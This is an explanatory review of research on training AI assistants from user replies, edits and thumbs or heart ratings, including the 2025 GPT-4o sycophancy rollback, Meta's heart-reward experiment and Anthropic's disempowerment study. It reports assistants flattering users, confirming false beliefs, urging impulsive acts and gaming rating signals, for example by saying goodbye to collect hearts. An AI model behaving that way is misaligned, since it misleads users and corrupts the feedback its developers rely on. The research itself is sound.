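An agent changing a flight booking may look up the reservation, ask about dates and check the rules before the customer replies again. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards every step equally if the booking ends up right, including mistakes the agent later repaired. *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* (Zhao, Wen and colleagues, 2026) introduces FACA, a method that uses the customer's next message to judge the steps the agent took since the customer's previous one.

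A reaction scores +1 if the customer confirms something, provides information the agent asked for, or ends the conversation satisfied. It scores −1 if they ask for clarification, challenge a proposal or change their mind, and 0 if they are vague. The method compares this score with the scores at the same point in other attempts at the task, so a friendly reaction earns nothing if every attempt received one. The total credit for a group of steps is

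credit = credit for the final outcome + 0.5 × credit for the reaction

The researchers trained agents on airline and retail tasks with simulated customers, and a program checked whether each task succeeded. Across nine sets of tasks, an 8-billion-parameter model had an average success rate of 34.7% when trained on outcomes alone and 40.6% when trained with FACA. For a 14-billion-parameter model, the rates were 42.5% and 52.7%. Each figure is an average over three training runs.

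The timing and content of the reactions both mattered. In a single run with the smaller model, FACA reached 39.4%. Moving each reaction one turn away from the steps it followed lowered this to 33.9%, and randomising whether reactions were positive or negative lowered it to 32.7%. Both results were slightly worse than the result from outcomes alone.

The largest gains were in telecoms support, where the larger model's success rate on one set of tasks rose from 26% to 84%. In these tasks, customers change settings on their own phones and report what happened, so their replies show whether the agent's advice worked. An airline customer usually can't see whether the agent has updated the database correctly. On some retail tasks, FACA did worse than training on outcomes alone. FACA also counts it against the agent when customers change their minds for reasons of their own.

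The simulated customers attached a hidden label to each message, such as "confirm" or "challenge", to show what they were doing. This gave Zhao and colleagues a large advantage, because they did not have to interpret the words. They leave open whether the method would work with real users, who don't supply labels.

### Edits to drafts

An edit is more specific than a reply because it shows which words the user changed. In *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, a language model writes a short description of the preference that would explain each edit, such as "bullet points, brief". When the user works on a new document, the method finds the most similar earlier documents, combines their descriptions and adds the result to the assistant's instructions. Over 200 documents, a simulated user had less editing to do with this method than with several others. The user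 can also read and correct the description, which is much harder with a preference stored in a model's weights. But the method assumes that a single preference explains all of a user's edits to a document, and that a draft the user leaves almost unchanged already satisfied that preference.

Real edits often have other causes. In *Actionable Feedback*, Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026) examined notes from 30,000 medical appointments, drafted by a deployed product and then edited by clinicians. They estimate that more than 45% of the edited notes contained at least one change that nothing in the model's input supported. For example, a clinician might add a test result that arrived after the visit. A model trained to produce the edited note from the original input would learn to make up test results. Such edits also violate the assumption in Misra and colleagues' feedback model that people edit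 towards what an ideal assistant would write, because even an ideal assistant could not report a result it had never received.

The notes are confidential, so Jeong and colleagues built a test from public hospital records. Small models drafted summaries of patients' stays, and GPT-5.5 edited the drafts to match what clinicians had written. Training on all the edits brought new drafts closer to the clinicians' versions but also increased unsupported content. The researchers then split each edit into its smallest meaningful changes and reversed those that relied on missing information or only reflected personal style. Training on the rest kept much of the improvement and largely avoided the unsupported content. Developers of an assistant for a single clinician would want to keep the style changes, since they are the best evidence of how that clinician likes to write.

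The draft also influences the edit. In an example from *Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples* (2025), a simulated user wanted text suitable for young children and received a draft in question-and-answer form. The user simplified the language but kept the format, so an assistant could easily conclude that they liked the format, though it had nothing to do with their preference. The same risk arises in *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (2026), which has a language model infer preferences from the changes a user didn't make as well as those they did. A user may leave a sentence alone because they like it, or only because it isn't worth rewriting.

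### Why the results differ

Liu and colleagues found that using users' complaints in training lowered WildBench scores, while Wang and colleagues found that it raised them. The two studies used complaints differently. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the new answer had to follow the complaint, even when the complaint contained information missing from the original request. Wang and colleagues' method, DRIFT, gained almost as much when the model wrote its new answers without seeing the complaint, so its gains came mainly from identifying which answers to avoid.

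Using a stronger model as a teacher can also make users' replies look more useful than they are. On WildBench, Mistral's score rose from −19 to 56 after training on GPT-4o-mini's answers to random requests, without any feedback from users. A study that compared only the scores before and after training would have attributed this improvement to users' replies instead of the teacher.

Filtering probably accounts for much of the difference between Liu and colleagues' results and those of Jin and colleagues. In Jin and colleagues' experiment, rewriting answers in response to users' replies raised the user-specific score by 23.4 points with filtering, but only 2.5 points without it. The filter removed rewrites that a reward model scored lower than the original answers, and rewrites of this kind seem to have done harm in Liu and colleagues' experiment. But because the filter relies on an existing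 reward model, it may discard good feedback from users with unusual tastes.

The choice of judge matters too. A reply is evidence of what one person wanted in one conversation, so training on replies should raise scores most when the judge considers that person's wishes. Jin and colleagues' results fit this, and a model that learned a minority taste could even score lower on a general test. None of these studies asked the people who wrote the replies to judge the new answers, which would be the most direct test.

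Simulated users are a doubtful substitute for real ones. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (Liu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) compared seven simulators with real users on the same tasks, taken from 1,000 WildChat and LMSYS conversations. The simulated users gave much more positive feedback and generally caused fewer misunderstandings. Real users wrote about 150 words per conversation, while language models prompted to act as users wrote between 309 and 2,102. A model trained specifically on real users' messages was more realistic. The gains that SDPO and FACA showed with simulated users may therefore be smaller with real people, who explain less and are harder to please.

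### Who is missing from the logs

WildChat and LMSYS contain conversations only from people who were willing to share them, and many of these people were testing chatbots that are now several generations old. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* acknowledges that these users may not represent how people use chatbots today. Training methods narrow the group further. Jin and colleagues kept only users with enough past conversations and meaningful feedback, and about 6,000 of the 20,000 conversations available to Kleine Buening and colleagues had no second message to learn from.

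Someone who doesn't reply may have got what they needed, but they may also have given up, switched to another chatbot, or accepted a wrong answer without noticing. Suppose 100 people each receive an answer and half are satisfied. If 10% of the satisfied users and 80% of the dissatisfied ones reply, the log will contain 5 replies from satisfied users and 40 from dissatisfied ones. A developer who read only the replies would think that 89% of the answers had failed. Complaints dominate the later turns of a conversation, perhaps partly because satisfied users have already left.

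In this example, 45 of the 55 silent users are satisfied, so silence is fairly good evidence of a good answer. But if only 20% of dissatisfied users reply and the rest give up, there are 85 silent users, of whom only 45 (53%) are satisfied. Silence is then almost no evidence of whether the answer was good. The second log differs mainly in having fewer complaints, which a developer could easily mistake for an improvement.

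## Ratings from deployed assistants

A thumbs-up is easier to process than a reply because the user has reduced their opinion to one of two values. Developers can count these ratings, use them to compare versions of an assistant, and train on them. But they still have to make assumptions about what the user was rating and which users bother to rate.

### The GPT-4o update

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and finished the next day. Users soon complained that it flattered them absurdly. The model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. Late on 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before a conversation. The next day, OpenAI started restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

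OpenAI published two explanations, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* and, on 2 May, the more detailed *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI's training combines several reward signals, such as whether answers are correct, whether they are safe and whether users like them. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also included more recent data and changes to the model's memory of users. Each change had looked beneficial on its own.

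The results of most of OpenAI's automated tests looked good, as did those of an A/B test in which a small number of users tried the new version. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but nobody had told them to look for sycophancy, and the release process included no test for it. OpenAI released the update because users seemed to like it, and later called this the wrong decision.

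OpenAI is a good source for these facts, since they concern its own actions, but it is less certain about the cause. Its "early assessment" was that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been restraining sycophancy, and that users' ratings probably amplified the shift. It added that memory makes sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it had no evidence of a broad effect. It didn't report testing the removal of each change separately, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the ratings contributed. In *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) draw on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees for a New York Times investigation. They report that OpenAI's teams blamed the weight given to exchanges that users had liked, which is stronger evidence that the ratings contributed but is still the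 company's own diagnosis.

A small change in the weight given to ratings could plausibly have had a large effect. Suppose a flattering answer scores 1 point lower than a candid one on the main signal but 3 points higher on predicted ratings. With a weight of 0.2 on the ratings, flattery changes the total by −1 + 0.2 × 3 = −0.4, so training discourages it. With a weight of 0.4, the change is +0.2, so training encourages it.

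### Why the user tests missed the problem

Training on ratings assumes that approval in the moment measures what the user wants overall. Someone may enjoy hearing that their business plan is brilliant and still want an assistant that would tell them if it wasn't. Researchers had reason to expect problems because Williams and colleagues had already seen chatbots learn to be manipulative from simulated approval. In later experiments, participants rated sycophantic answers more highly.

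The A/B test measured thumbs ratings, choices between pairs of answers, and usage. It could not expose the mistake because the training had relied on the same kind of evidence. Even usage, which might seem more trustworthy because people have little reason to return to an assistant that doesn't help them, reportedly favored the sycophantic version. According to four employees whom Hill and Valentino-DeVries cite, users were more likely to come back to it daily.

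The complaints don't show what most users wanted either, because they came from the most vocal users. OpenAI had another standard, its published principles for the model's behaviour, which discourage sycophancy, but restoring the earlier version didn't fully meet it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic, and these included the March version that OpenAI had just restored.

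### A randomised test at Meta

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports a controlled experiment, which OpenAI's accounts do not. The researchers compared three versions of Meta's chatbot that differed only in how heavily their training weighted the heart reactions users could add to answers. They trained a reward model to predict hearts and combined it with reward models for helpfulness and safety, whose weights stayed at 0.7 and 0.3. They randomly assigned users to the three versions, each of which answered at least a million prompts.

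| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The goodbyes arose because users often gave a heart to close a pleasant conversation. Messages containing "bye" were therefore twice as likely as average to receive one, and the reward model wrongly attributed the hearts partly to the goodbyes. In one example, a user greeted the chatbot and it replied that it had been nice chatting. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original.

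Only about 0.1% of answers received a heart, so the 28% increase means roughly 1.3 hearts per thousand answers instead of 1. The reward model counted all the other answers as negative examples, although most people who like an answer probably don't give it a heart. The 9.7% increase is also less certain than the reported p-value of 0.034 implies, because the researchers' calculation treats every prompt as independent, but a single user can give several hearts.

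Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because new users who gave them were more likely to be active 8 to 14 days after their first use, which the researchers took as a sign of long-term satisfaction. But people who already like the chatbot probably both give more hearts and return more often. If so, persuading others to give hearts would not make them any happier a week later. The researchers leave training for retention or trust to future work.

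### Ratings of Claude conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, examined whether people approve of conversations that may be bad for them. They studied Claude, the assistant made by Anthropic, where some of them work. They consider a person disempowered to the extent that the person's beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgments are not authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. A transcript seldom shows whether this has happened. The researchers therefore mostly measured *disempowerment potential*, the risk that a conversation could lead to it, and distinguished three kinds:

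1. Reality distortion potential, for example when the assistant confirms a user's unfounded belief that they are under surveillance.
2. Value judgment distortion potential, for example when a user lets the assistant decide whether they are a good person.
3. Action distortion potential, for example when the assistant writes a user's messages to a partner and the user sends them unchanged.

A language model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated each kind from "none" to "severe" in 1.5 million conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. Anthropic estimates that severe potential occurred in about 1 in 1,300 conversations for reality distortion, 1 in 2,100 for value judgments and 1 in 6,000 for actions.

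To study approval, the researchers used a separate sample of 563,612 interactions that users had rated between October 2024 and November 2025. Users gave a thumbs-up to 79.8% of them. The table compares this baseline with the thumbs-up rate when the potential was moderate or severe, and when the conversation contained signs that the distortion had actually occurred.

| Kind of distortion | Moderate or severe potential | Signs that it had occurred |
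|---|---|---|
| Reality | Above baseline | Above baseline |
| Value judgment | Above baseline | Well below baseline |
| Action | Above baseline | Well below baseline |

The low ratings in the last column suggest that some people changed their minds after acting on the assistant's advice, as shoppers did when they learned what they had bought. But the ratings are low partly because of how these cases were identified. The classifier often recognised them because the user expressed regret, for instance by saying "it wasn't me" about a message they had sent, and someone who writes that is likely to click thumbs-down. People who regretted a message but never told Claude aren't included.

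The exception for reality distortion is more troubling. These users appeared to have adopted false beliefs, and in some cases to have acted on them by ending relationships or confronting people, but still rated the conversations highly. Asking them again later would not help if they still held the beliefs.

The high ratings for conversations with disempowerment potential may also be partly due to how the researchers selected conversations. They instructed the screening model to flag users who never pushed back, or whose gratitude seemed out of proportion to the help they received. Such users are probably more likely to click thumbs-up regardless of how the conversation affects them.

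### A poor measure or a real wish to defer

According to Sharma and colleagues, the high ratings may reflect "a robust human desire to defer", or short-term ratings like these may be a poor guide to what people want in the longer run.

The second reading is quite plausible for some decisions. In one of the researchers' synthetic conversations, an overwhelmed user has a report due, hasn't eaten by one o'clock and asks the assistant to "just decide for me". One answer tells them to eat and then work for 45 minutes. Another gives much the same advice but leaves the choice to them. A language model grader classified the first answer as supporting disempowerment. But many people in that position would want the first answer and still be glad of it the next day.

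It is less plausible for false beliefs. A user who asks whether their neighbours are spying on them may be pleased to hear "yes", but presumably wants that answer only if it is true.

Users can also stay attached to an agreeable assistant long after they rate it. Fortune (2026) reported that 0.1% of ChatGPT's users, by its estimate about 100,000 people, still used GPT-4o every day shortly before OpenAI retired it on 13 February. Some of them protested, partly because they found the newer model cold. They had had months to form this opinion, but GPT-4o's agreeable answers may also have shaped it during that time.

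The Claude data cannot show which of the two readings is right because nothing was randomised. Nobody knows how the same users would have rated a less directive or less flattering answer to the same message. A trial could randomly vary how directive the assistant is and ask people weeks later whether they were glad of the advice. Anthropic also calls for randomised trials, along with interviews and studies that follow users across conversations.

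Developers don't have to train assistants directly on users' ratings. Sharma and colleagues tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They had Claude write up to 32 answers to each of 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering answers, then picked the one that the reward model scored highest. This didn't change the share of disempowering answers much. The reward model didn't reliably discourage disempowerment, but it didn't strongly favour it either, as the raw ratings might suggest it would.

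### Who presses the button

Suppose that satisfied users who rate always click thumbs-up and dissatisfied ones always click thumbs-down. Let q be the share of interactions that satisfy the user, r₊ the share of satisfied users who rate, and r₋ the share of dissatisfied users who rate. Then

thumbs-up per interaction = q × r₊

thumbs-down per interaction = (1 − q) × r₋

The developer observes the two quantities on the left but has three unknowns, so q is not identifiable. Dividing the first equation by the second gives

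q / (1 − q) = (thumbs-up / thumbs-down) × (r₋ / r₊)

In the Claude sample, users gave about 3.95 thumbs-up for every thumbs-down. If satisfied and dissatisfied users were equally likely to rate, about 80% of interactions were satisfactory. If dissatisfied users were twice as likely to rate, the share is 89%, and if satisfied users were twice as likely, it is 66%.

The distortion can be much larger. Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, cite a deployed system whose ratings implied a quality of 34%, while a corrected estimate was 83%. By the formula above, dissatisfied users would have to be about 9.5 times as likely to rate as satisfied ones. They then simulated biased ratings on a public dataset, using GPT-4's scores as the truth. Each of their statistical models that used only vague assumptions, with no outside knowledge of how often people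 respond, missed the true average by 22 to 33 percentage points. Rough knowledge of the response rates reduced the error to between 4 and 13 points.

Morandi and Viswanathan argue that a company can get this knowledge from its feedback records. That seems too optimistic, since the records contain only the two quantities on the left of the equations. Ratings requested from a random sample of users would be a better source, if most of those users answered.

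Selection can also distort comparisons between kinds of conversation. Suppose 75% of users are satisfied with both coding help and personal advice. Coding help will get 75% thumbs-up if everyone is equally likely to rate it, but personal advice will get 86% if satisfied users are twice as likely as dissatisfied ones to rate it. The hearts in Meta's data clustered in areas such as personal writing and bonding with the chatbot. Sharma and colleagues found that conversations with disempowerment potential got higher ratings in every subject area, so the subject alone probably doesn't explain the difference. But people with the same kind of problem may still differ in how readily they rate.

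Timing probably explains a little of the gap. The thumbs-up rate rose from 75.7% in October 2024 to 83.7% a year later, and disempowerment potential became more common over the same period. Conversations with this potential are therefore more likely to come from months when ratings were higher overall. If they were twice as common from June 2025 onwards as before, timing alone would put their thumbs-up rate about 1 percentage point above the baseline.

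The classifier also adds some error. More than 95% of its labels were within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels, so a person might have labeled some of the "moderate" conversations "mild".

### What the companies changed

After withdrawing the update, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process. It also promised to block releases over issues such as deception or personality even when A/B tests look good, give more weight to expert testers, and let volunteers try some models early. Testing directly for sycophancy is sensible because the result doesn't depend on whether users enjoy being flattered. Direct tests can also find problems too rare to noticeably affect an average rating. If severe reality distortion potential occurs in 1 in 1,300 conversations, a thumbs-down on every one of them would lower the overall approval rate by less than 0.1 percentage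 points.

OpenAI also said that it would weight long-term satisfaction heavily and give users more control over ChatGPT's personality. It didn't explain how it would measure long-term satisfaction. Return visits are easy to count, but the sycophantic version had done better on that measure too. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the newer, safer model wasn't connecting with users, and shared a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. This shows that OpenAI had a strong commercial reason to care about return visits, but not that it trained its models on them.

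In 2026, Anthropic wrote that sycophancy had declined with each generation of its models, but that reducing it further would not be enough, because users often invite the assistant to judge for them. Its safeguards mostly examined single exchanges and could miss patterns that develop over time. Sharma and colleagues note that developers now also train on synthetic data based on written principles, although human feedback remains central. They propose training on long-term outcomes, having assistants check in with users occasionally, and letting assistants remember what each user values. An assistant with this memory might notice that a message it is drafting doesn't sound like something the user would stand by. It would also have more information about what the user likes to hear, and OpenAI had already found that memory can make sycophancy worse.
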